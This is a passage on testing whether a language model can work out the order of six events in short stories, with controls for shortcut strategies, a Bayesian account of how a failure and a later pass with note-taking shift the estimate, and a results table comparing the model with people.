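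**Controls for false success.** Each story has six events, and the question is whether one came before another. The correct answer is "yes" half the time. The events have no natural order, so general knowledge won't help. Half the stories tell the events in the order they happened, so a program that always relied on the order of telling would get all of those right and all the others wrong.

In the first result, the model must answer in one word. It gets 95% of the in-order stories right but only 20% of the others. It says "yes" half the time, so a bias towards one answer does not explain its errors. The errors look like those of the crude program.

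A researcher estimated beforehand that 40% of systems with the ability would fail this version of the test, as would 95% of systems without it. If she started from even odds that the model had the ability, the chance is about 30% now that it has failed.

A colleague suggests that the model failed because of a demand of the task, which gave it nowhere to work out the order. If so, the model should do better when it can take notes or when the stories are shorter, and people in a hurry should make the same mistake. The tester runs all the checks, along with a control in which the model copies out the story before answering, which adds text without working out the order.

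| Version | Told in order | Told out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one-word answer | 95% | 20% |
| Model, one-word answer, two events | 97% | 85% |
| Model, copies the story first | 95% | 24% |
| Model, may write notes | 96% | 91% |
| People, no time limit | 96% | 90% |
| People, five seconds to read and answer | 93% | 62% |

All the predictions hold. The instruction to write notes gave no hint about how to order the events, and the model's settings did not change, so the tester has not taught it the skill. She had expected 5% of systems with the ability to fail with notes, and 95% of those without it. If the two results are independent given whether the system has the ability, passing with notes raises the probability that it does from 30% to 89%. A failure would have lowered that probability to 2%, and any further excuse for the failure would have needed its own successful predictions.

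She then repeats the version with notes, using diary entries written by someone else, in case the model was relying on a quirk in her stories. The model gets 88% of the out-of-order entries right.

The model can work out the order of six events about as well as the adults tested if it can write notes. When it has to reply in one word, it usually answers as if the events happened in the order the story tells them. The 20% figure is the relevant one for anyone who plans to use it for one-word answers.
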